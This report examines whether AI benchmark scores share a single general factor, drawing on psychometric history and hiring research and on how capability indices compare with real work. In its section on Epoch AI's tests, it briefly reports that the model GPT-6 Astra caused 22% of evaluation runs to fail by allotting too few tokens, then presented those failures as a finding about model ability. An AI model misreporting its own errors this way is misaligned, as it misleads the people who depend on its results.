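The studies marked as history predate 2025 and mostly cover models that answered short questions without extended reasoning, so their factor counts are weak evidence about current agents.

Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for choosing how many factors to keep. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule give one factor, but a criterion that rewards better fit gives four. In Ilić and Gignac's study, parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the scores poorly. They added a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, along with extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

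The number of models also affects which factors these methods keep. With 4,395 models, random scores produce eigenvalues barely above 1, so parallel analysis can detect weaker factors than it can with 96 models. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would produce many eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule could easily keep factors that reflect chance.

The number of abilities that a study finds may depend most on which tests it includes. Burnell and colleagues included tests of how well a model predicts the next word in ordinary text, which hardly appear in current indices. Training a model to follow instructions tended to go with worse scores on these tests and better scores on reasoning, so the two kinds of test fell into separate factors. Without the next-word tests, one of the three factors would probably have disappeared. The fit was poor with 29 models, but a second statistical method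 grouped the tasks in nearly the same way. The *ADELE technical blog* links the conflicting counts to incomplete sets of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

### Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that academic tests don't. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores to qualify, the main analyses use the 96 that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (customer service by AI agents).

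Zhu set numerical thresholds for four hypotheses, one of which had two parts. According to file records, Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data. This is weaker evidence than public registration, because Zhu deposited the plan only afterwards and the leaderboard was already public.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Supported |
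| That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Supported |
| Removing the date trend shrinks its share | At least 15 points | 14.9 points (interval −5.3 to 32.7) | Not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after date adjustment | It keeps only one factor | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Supported with linear methods |

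The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variance, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of 12. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57. Since the first component left only 2.47 for the other eleven combined, the second would have had to account for almost two-thirds of the remaining variance to pass.

Zhu also forced the date-adjusted analysis to produce three factors, and all four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on the same one. This is weak evidence of a separate economic ability, because AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, loaded on that factor at 0.69, more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks (0.54 and 0.50).

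For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One version used the average of the eleven scores, and the other reduced them to three factors. Zhu fitted each version on four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every configuration had been in the test group. Zhu recalculated the factors each time so the test group couldn't influence them.

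The three factors accounted for 81% of the variance in the economic scores, compared with 77% for the average. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error fell by 0.037, or about a sixth. The improvement was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The error fell slightly more on the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work.

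These gains come from ridge regression, a linear method in which each additional point on an input changes the prediction by a fixed amount. The result reverses with tree-based methods, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. With these methods, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, and the error rose by 0.23 or 0.18, depending on the method.

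The plan hadn't specified a method, and Zhu reported ridge regression because it had the lowest error. Trees fitted the economic scores worse whichever version they used, so the reversal may only mean that 96 configurations are too few for trees to use three inputs well. But a gain this small, from a method chosen after the results were known, needs to be repeated on another dataset.

The structural and predictive results can both be right. The structural test checks whether a group of benchmarks shares enough extra variation to form a separate factor. The predictive test checks whether a model's pattern of scores improves predictions beyond what its average score provides. A modest but real pattern, such as a difference between coding and law scores, can fail the first test and pass the second.

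Neither test can show that GDPval predicts how a model will do at a particular firm. The predictive test also can't show how well academic benchmarks alone predict paid work, because its predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks. Even with three factors, some predictions were far off. Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than predicted from its other scores, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored noticeably lower than predicted.

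### What raises all the scores together

A general factor shows that scores rise and fall together, but not why. Model size is one reason. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values in its network). Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Kearns estimated each model's score on each set of puzzles from its size, then correlated the differences between the actual and estimated scores. The average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the correlation, but a model that does better than others of its size on one set still tends to do better on other sets.

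Kearns concludes more strongly that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then built a statistical model that lets size influence the factors and relates ability to scores with an S-shaped curve. It produced two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36%. But a version with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%). The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have split the general factor.

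If larger models are better at most things because they are larger, then size is a cause of ability rather than a rival explanation, and subtracting its effect also removes real ability. Adjusting for size is still useful for measuring how much two models of the same size differ.

The trend over release dates also partly reflects real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods as well as more computing power. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. Removing that trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Zhu estimated a similar drop, but with much less certainty. Both results suggest that the general factor is weaker, though still dominant, among models from the same period, which are usually the ones a buyer compares.

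Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. With four models and four tests, the first component would explain more than half of the variance even if the scores were random, so the later figure is very weak evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

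Shared training data is another possible cause. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so their models may pick up the same knowledge and have the same gaps. Developers also prepare for the benchmarks they know their customers watch. If every developer prepares for the same ten tests, and some have more money to spend on this than others, scores on all ten will rise together even if the preparation helps with nothing else.

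Uneven preparation has the opposite effect. If one developer trains a model on mathematics problems and another doesn't, a mathematics benchmark will favour the first model more than other benchmarks do. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing. The rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks, and a single dimension described nearly all of the scores.

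This is good evidence that some of the usual disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in preparation rather than in underlying potential. It supports using a single ranking when a company plans to train a model on its own tasks. The disagreement still matters to a company that will use the model as released, because a model already trained on contracts may be better at them.

### The "Claudiness" dimension

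Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for a second dimension in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights. The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the remaining components looked like noise.

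Tests of agents that do office work, operate a computer or play a factory-building game had the largest positive weights in the second component. Tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had negative weights. The component got its name because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. But if the contingent explanation is closer to the truth, a high score on public benchmarks is much weaker evidence of how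 a model will do on an unusual task that no developer has trained for.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, though even that is compatible with skills carrying over well between tasks.

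Newer models fit the pattern only in part. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall but was relatively weak on hard physics, which fits the pattern. However, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on command-line work and office workflows, the kinds of agentic tests on which Claude models used to stand out. When Zhu forced a three-factor solution on the July 2026 data, the factors still separated agentic work from academic knowledge and hard physics. The contrast between agentic and academic skills therefore probably persists, but its link to one company looks weaker than in 2025.

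### What the first factor leaves over

The size of the first factor depends on which models and tests go into the analysis. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the shared variance explained by the first factor rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. In Epoch AI's more varied set of benchmarks, the first component explained only about half of the total variance. None of these percentages shows whether the remaining variance is noise.

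Krakauer removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and examined what remained. Most pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer reads as a sign of specialisation. But arithmetic alone produces almost the same figure. When five benchmarks count about equally in the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

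The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. The leftover correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between grade-school arithmetic and short programming problems. These groupings are tentative because they are based on only 19 models.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, as expected if a general factor underlies both. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who needed that kind of visual reasoning would have learned almost nothing from the standard average.

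The reliability figures that Ilić and Gignac published for their twelve tests are the clearest evidence that the remainder isn't all noise. The average reliability was 0.91, which means that random error accounted for roughly 9% of the variance in scores. The general factor accounted for 66%, so about a quarter came from something else. Some of that quarter may come from the format of particular tests instead of any skill a user would care about, but it would appear again if the same models took similar tests.

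## What standardised tests of people teach, and where the comparison fails

Psychologists still disagree about what the general factor in people's test scores means. But employers, colleges and armies have used such scores to choose and place millions of people, so there is far more evidence on how well one score predicts performance in a particular job for people than for AI models.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

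The argument began in 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared the school results of a small group of boys with their musical ability and their ability to tell two tones apart. The results correlated like this:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
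| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations are all positive, and they shrink fairly steadily towards the right and the bottom. Spearman attributed both patterns to one "common fundamental Function", which psychologists now call g. If g is all that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. For example, loadings of 0.9 for classics and 0.7 for music would give a correlation of 0.63, which is the value Spearman found.

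Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, produced the same kind of table with dice. Each die stood for one small ability, and a test score was the sum of several dice. Two tests correlated if they shared dice. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. No die counted in more than five of the ten tests, so there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to imitate 36 boys taking the tests, and the scores still passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

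Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand to get this result, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. In a later version of the theory, each test uses a random sample from a large pool of small abilities, which he called bonds. If one test uses 64% of the bonds and another uses 36%, they correlate at √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, just as they would if their loadings on g were 0.8 and 0.6. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a pool of bonds available to every test is just general ability divided into parts. That seems a fair objection to the later version, but not to the dice experiment, where no die counted in more than half of the tests.

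In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed a third explanation. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In their model, ability x_i stops growing when

x_i = K_i + M_i1x_1 + M_i2x_2 + …

Here K_i is the level ability i would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every K independently, so that nobody had a general ability, and set every M to 0.05. The correlations between abilities were still close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well.

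With 16 tests, suitable assumptions make the three explanations almost indistinguishable:

| Explanation | Assumption | Correlation between any two tests |
|---|---|---|
| One cause | Every test has a loading of 0.71 on g | 0.50 |
| Overlapping samples | Every test uses a random half of the bonds | 0.50 |
| Mutual reinforcement | Each ability gains 5% of the level of each of the other 15 | 0.51 |

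In each case the first component accounts for a little over half of the variance, so a general factor doesn't prove there is a single cause. Choosing between the explanations takes other evidence. Critics of Thomson's theory point out that brain damage sometimes destroys one narrow ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if tests share most of their bonds. The mutual reinforcement model can explain why scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, since the abilities haven't yet had time to affect each other.

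Krakauer applies the same distinction to AI, separating a general factor that summarises scores from one that causes them. Model size would be a single cause, overlapping training data would correspond to Thomson's bonds, and mutual reinforcement might occur if training in programming also improves reasoning. Developers can test for this by training a model hard on one skill and checking whether others improve, an experiment that psychologists can't easily run on people.

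### How well one score predicts performance

Spearman didn't think a general score settled who should get a job. Critics complained that high marks in Greek syntax don't show whether a man can command troops, and Spearman wanted to settle such questions by measurement. Examiners would determine how accurately each test measured general intelligence, then how much general intelligence mattered for a post compared with specific abilities, training, honesty and zeal.

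Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on that second question. Using a US government analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, they put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, and 0.23 for unskilled jobs.

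These figures include a large correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores are close together, and the correlation with performance is lower among them than among all applicants. Researchers correct for this by estimating how much hiring narrowed the range of scores. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that these corrections were often too large. The estimates of narrowing came from studies in which firms had tested applicants. But about 80% of studies tested current employees, whom firms had usually hired on other grounds, so hiring had probably narrowed the range of their scores very little.

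The revised figure for general ability was 0.31. A later analysis of studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), covered 40,740 people in 153 samples and gave a figure of 0.22.

Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that the low figures come from relying on supervisors' ratings. In one set of older data, they calculate that general ability correlates at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job performance, but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Ratings can reflect office politics and how much of the work a supervisor sees. But a hands-on test is still a test, and it may miss how someone behaves on an ordinary day. The dispute continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, again defended the use of cognitive ability tests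 in hiring and admissions.

Both arguments apply to AI indices. An index may predict scores on another benchmark much better than it predicts whether a firm's staff find a model useful. Range restriction matters because a buyer usually compares a few strong models, not every model since 2023. Zhu's average explained 77% of the variance in economic benchmark scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. If the scores on a buyer's shortlist are a quarter as spread out and the prediction errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.42. This buyer needs the lower figure because the choice is among shortlisted models, whereas an employer needs the correlation among applicants.

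Measures designed for a particular job generally predicted job performance better than general ability did. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list average correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job. Work samples are only slightly ahead of general ability, at 0.31, and results for all these measures vary widely between workplaces. Cucina and Hayes add that job knowledge correlates at about 0.50 with general ability, so an employer who tests one is partly testing the other.

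College admissions tests predict college grades about as well as tests predict job performance, if the higher estimates for jobs are right. FairTest, a group that criticises the SAT, reports in *What is the SAT?* that the College Board puts the correlation between SAT scores and first-year college grades at 0.51. The College Board's *National SAT Validity Study*, of more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges, found that the SAT predicted college performance about as well as school grades did, and that the two together predicted it best.

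The balance between school grades and test scores as predictors differs at the most selective colleges. According to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues found in 2025 that students with perfect school grades of 4.0 earned first-year averages less than 0.1 points higher than those with 3.2. They also found that students with lower test scores were more likely to struggle. Range restriction may partly explain the weak result for grades, since a college that rejects most applicants probably takes someone with a 3.2 only if the rest of the application is outstanding.

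### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a group, and it says surprisingly little about any one member. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, the figures for general ability work out like this:

| Correlation | Share of variance in performance | Chance that the higher scorer of two people performs better | Chance that someone at the 84th percentile of scores performs above average |
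|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% | 72% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% | 59% |

Even at 0.51, the lower scorer does better a third of the time. But someone who makes many choices can still gain a lot from a weak correlation. Schmidt and Hunter use a formula from 1949 by Hubert Brogden, a psychologist who worked for the US Army:

gain per hire = validity × standard deviation of performance × average score of those hired

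Suppose a firm hires the top 30% of applicants, whose test scores average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. Suppose also that one standard deviation of job performance is worth $16,000 a year, which is Schmidt and Hunter's minimum for a job that pays $40,000. Compared with hiring at random, the firm gains about $9,500 a year per hire if the test's validity is 0.51, and $4,100 if it is 0.22. The total gain is fairly predictable over a thousand hires, but a company that buys one model makes a single choice, and the result could easily be disappointing even if the index is valid on average.

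### Selecting people and placing them

The formula applies to selection, in which an employer takes the best people from a pool and rejects the rest. Armies must also do classification, which means assigning each recruit to one of many jobs. A general score is useful for selection, but it is useless for classification if every recruit gets a job and ability matters equally in all of them, because moving a strong recruit to a different job moves the benefit there without increasing the total.

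In 1959 Brogden worked out how much separate predictions for each job could add. Suppose each prediction has validity R, the predictions for different jobs correlate at r, and every recruit goes to the job with the highest prediction. The average gain over random assignment, in standard deviations of performance, is

gain = R × √(1 − r) × e_m

where e_m is the expected value of the highest of m independent draws from a bell curve. For five jobs it is 1.16. With a validity of 0.5, the gains are:

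| Correlation between predictions | Gain from classification |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 |

Because of the square root, the gain from classification shrinks slowly as the predictions become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the gain is still 45% of what it would be if the predictions were uncorrelated.

The US military gets both kinds of score from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which recruits take. A general score from four of its subtests, the AFQT, determines who can enlist, and composites of various subtests help to decide who can train for which job. Cucina and Hayes report that the AFQT predicts hands-on job performance with a validity of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for the aptitude composites. Some of the difference may come from the wider range of knowledge in the composites rather than from specific aptitudes,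 because the AFQT covers only verbal and mathematical skills.

The opposing view is that specific aptitudes add very little to the predictions made from general ability. In a 1994 study of US Air Force recruits subtitled "Not much more than g", Ree, Earles and Teachout found that general ability was the best predictor of performance in all seven jobs they studied, and that the rest of the ASVAB profile improved the predictions only slightly. However, studies of this kind have often used aptitudes that correlate highly with general ability, which leaves those aptitudes little room to improve the predictions.

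The two views are more compatible than they seem, because an improvement in prediction that looks negligible for selection can be worthwhile for classification. Suppose general ability predicts performance with a validity of 0.50, and adding the profile raises this to 0.52. The profile's contribution to the prediction then has a standard deviation of √(0.52² − 0.50²), or 0.14. If this contribution is uncorrelated across jobs, using it to place recruits in five jobs raises average performance by 0.17 standard deviations, worth about $2,700 a year per person in the earlier example. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers have to estimate the profile's weights from limited data.

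A company choosing AI models has an easier problem than an army, because a model can do any number of jobs at once. The company could use the strongest model everywhere, so a profile helps only when another model is better at a particular task. If a company has ten candidates and knows exactly how well each does every task, choosing the best model for each task gives performance 1.54 standard deviations above the candidates' average. Using the model with the best average for everything gives about 1.31, or 85% as much, if performance on different tasks correlates at 0.73, the median for pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's data. If the candidates are close in overall strength and the correlation between tasks is only 0.2, the share falls to 45%. But the company doesn't know the true performance, and noise in the profile can easily lead it to choose the wrong model.

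### When a subscore is worth reporting

Exam boards face a similar problem when students ask for separate marks, or subscores, in each topic. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the student's true ability in the topic better than the total score does.

The true subscore is the average a student would get over endless versions of that part of the exam. An observed subscore's reliability is the share of the variance in true subscores that it accounts for. The observed total accounts for a share of c² × R_t, where c is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and R_t is the total's reliability. The subscore passes if its reliability is higher than c² × R_t.

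Suppose the coding part of a test has ten tasks and a reliability of 0.60, and the whole test has a reliability of 0.95. If true coding ability correlates at 0.9 with the true total, the total accounts for 0.81 × 0.95, or 77%, of the variance in true coding ability. The coding score accounts for only 60%. Someone who wants the best coder should therefore use the total rather than the coding score, because the total includes many more tasks, nearly all of which carry some information about coding.

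A subscore can pass this test in two ways. The coding part could have more tasks, but it would need at least 23 of similar quality to predict better than the total. Or coding could be more distinct from the other abilities. If the correlation were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the total would account for only 47%, and even the ten-task score would be worth reporting. Haberman also considered a weighted combination of subscore and total, which predicts at least as well as either if the weights are right.

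A radar chart replaces an index's single score with a separate spoke for each ability. If each spoke depends on a handful of tasks, the differences the chart shows between models may be mostly noise, and its user could choose worse than someone who looked only at the total.

Whole benchmarks often do better. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a typical test would be a better guide to the ability it measures than a measure of the general factor would be, because the tests had an average reliability of 0.91 and the general factor accounted for only about 73% of the variance left after removing random error. But the models in that data differed greatly in strength. Reliability is lower among models of similar strength, because the true differences shrink while the random error stays the same. The total score also becomes less reliable, so anyone publishing subscores should apply Haberman's test to the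 group of models that readers are likely to compare.

### Where models differ from people

The mathematics of correlations, classification and subscores works for any set of scores. Conclusions about what a score means don't transfer so easily.

AI developers can prepare a model for a benchmark far more thoroughly than students can prepare for an exam. They can generate thousands of similar problems, train the model on them and check its score after every round. Krakauer describes a feedback loop between benchmark makers and laboratories that has no equivalent in the testing of people. He also notes that Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what models show on benchmarks achievement instead of intelligence, because it looks more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

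Researchers also have far fewer models than people to study, and the models are related. Developers design each one to improve on earlier ones, and Zhu's 96 configurations include the same model at several settings. Those configurations provide much less evidence than 96 unrelated people would, so standard formulas can make a correlation look more precise than it is.

Human tests are also designed around human weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues argue for using them anyway, because benchmarks of complete tasks don't reveal which basic abilities a model lacks, whereas psychologists designed neuropsychological tests to isolate such abilities. But a test can measure something different when a model takes it. In one working memory test they used, people search boxes for hidden tokens and have to remember where they have looked. Models don't remember earlier turns unless the software supplies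 them, so the researchers gave the models a full record of their moves.

People scored 0.98 out of 1 with the same record and 0.90 without it, which suggests that remembering was the hard part for them. Several models scored close to zero on the harder image version even with the record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what was already in the image, so it seems to have struggled mainly with using the picture. People found pattern puzzles harder as text than as images, while models generally showed the reverse. Only 11 people took the memory test and nine took the text puzzles, but the differences are large.

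These results support using human tests to diagnose particular failures, if researchers examine the errors as well as the scores. But they don't justify giving a model an IQ or assuming that a model and a person with the same score have the same ability.

Someone who passes a law exam almost certainly has everyday skills too, such as remembering yesterday's meeting, reading a clock and asking for help when an instruction makes no sense, so employers rarely test for them. A model that passes the same exam may lack them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model when Google released it in 2025, averaged only 0.41 on the easy image version of the box search, and its score varied widely over three identical runs. People averaged 0.96 without any record of their moves. Newer models may well not have this weakness, but their exam scores wouldn't show whether they do.

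In the study of selective colleges, Friedman and colleagues found that students from different backgrounds with the same test score went on to do about equally well. A hospital that treats a model's medical exam score like a graduate's assumes that people and models with the same score will also do about equally well. Testing that assumption would require giving people and models with equal scores the same work and comparing how well they do it.

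## What one number misses on real tasks

Few buyers can run a comparison like that before choosing a model, so most have to trust that an index tracks performance on their kind of work. How far they can trust it depends largely on how close together the models on their shortlist are.

### Why near-equals are hard to separate

Suppose an index correlates at r with scores on a task, and both follow a bell curve across models. For two models picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher index also does the task better is

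P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If r is 0.79, the chance is 79%. This is about as strong as the typical agreement Epoch AI found between two benchmarks of the same kind. Range restriction lowers the correlation on a shortlist of similar models. If u is the spread of index scores on the shortlist, as a fraction of the spread among all models, the correlation on the shortlist is

r_s = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

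The formula assumes that the index predicts the task with equally large errors for strong and weak models.

| Spread on the shortlist, compared with all models | Correlation | Chance that the higher-indexed model does the task better |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.79 | 79% |
| Half | 0.54 | 68% |
| A quarter | 0.31 | 60% |
| A tenth | 0.13 | 54% |

In October, five leading models were within three points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In that month's *Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give scores of 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's data also includes models that score below 60, so the bottom row is probably closest to the choice among these five.

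Models with similar index scores can still differ widely on the task. When the spread of index scores shrinks to a quarter of its original size, the spread of task scores shrinks only to about 64%, because the index doesn't capture most of the remaining differences. If a shortlist has five models whose index and task scores correlate at 0.31, the index leader performs the task 0.36 standard deviations better than the shortlist's average, while the best model for the task performs 1.16 standard deviations better. Choosing by index gets the buyer less than a third of the possible gain.

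Real scores look much like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, lists six models with their scores on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index and on many separate tests. These four tests have results for all six models and are not close to saturation:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE | FrontierCode Main | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
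| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 53.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% | 52.1% |

Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 60 comparisons across the four tests. The model with the higher index won 35 of them, or 58%. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the model with the highest index came last and the one with the lowest came second. OpenAI chose which tests to publish and presumably favored those on which Astra did well, but leaving Astra out hardly changes the result (25 of 40, or 62.5%). Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and six models is a very small sample.

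Two of these models, Astra and Sol, were 0.3 points apart on this version of the index, but Astra solved 64.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and Sol solved 22.4%. That test, which this version didn't include, has 70 tasks taken from scientists' own research workflows. Artificial Analysis added it to the index in October, so the index now reflects this difference. But that was possible only because somebody had built the test, and nobody will build one for most companies' work.

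### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. The October round gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

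*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how the models did against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with work that met an average of 65% of the items on the grading rubric. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The missing items could ruin a whole task. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens (the units of text a model processes), so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric score is also an average, so a competent analysis can earn points even when the data is faulty.

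In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Again, none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied for first on the ECI. In October, Astra had led Fable by three points on the ECI but tied with it on the work tasks.

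Fable 5.2's 17-point lead would matter to Epoch AI, since someone has to find and fix every failure, but a test with 11 tasks measures the gap only roughly. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the gap would probably be real. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and luck could fairly easily explain the gap.

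The tasks also reflect the tastes of one employer. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. Another firm might have liked the detail. Epoch AI had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. The scores therefore cover only work that models still struggle with and understate how useful the models are at Epoch AI overall.

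The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the test first appeared, though the newer models also had better supporting software, so the gain isn't entirely due to the models. Capability indices also show rapid progress, but even the best model here fell short of the professional on more than four projects in five.

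### Different work, different leaders

The best model can differ from one field to another. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 on the ECI, but Lee's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering put a different model ahead in each. Astra led in mathematics with a record 170, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A score of 170 in mathematics means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170. A software company choosing between the two by general score would have picked the weaker one for software engineering, at least on these benchmarks.

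Comparing models within one field, such as coding, doesn't settle which one suits a task either. In OpenAI's results, Astra beat Fable 5.1 on three coding benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. Epoch AI uses a different collection of coding benchmarks, and both sets of results can be accurate. A company choosing a model to maintain its old database needs to know which tests resemble that job.

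Two tests of office work also gave opposite results. In version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first overall and first on AA-Briefcase, where agents work through projects with thousands of source files. Astra led on GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, by 33.2% to 26.2%. GDP.pdf has only 100 tasks, so the gap is about seven tasks, and some of it may be luck.

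Even within one benchmark, a new model can improve in one area and get worse in another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 90 Elo points overall on AA-Briefcase. Astra's analysis was better, but Sol still led all models on presentation. A consultant who checks every figure but has no time to redo the slides could reasonably keep using Sol.

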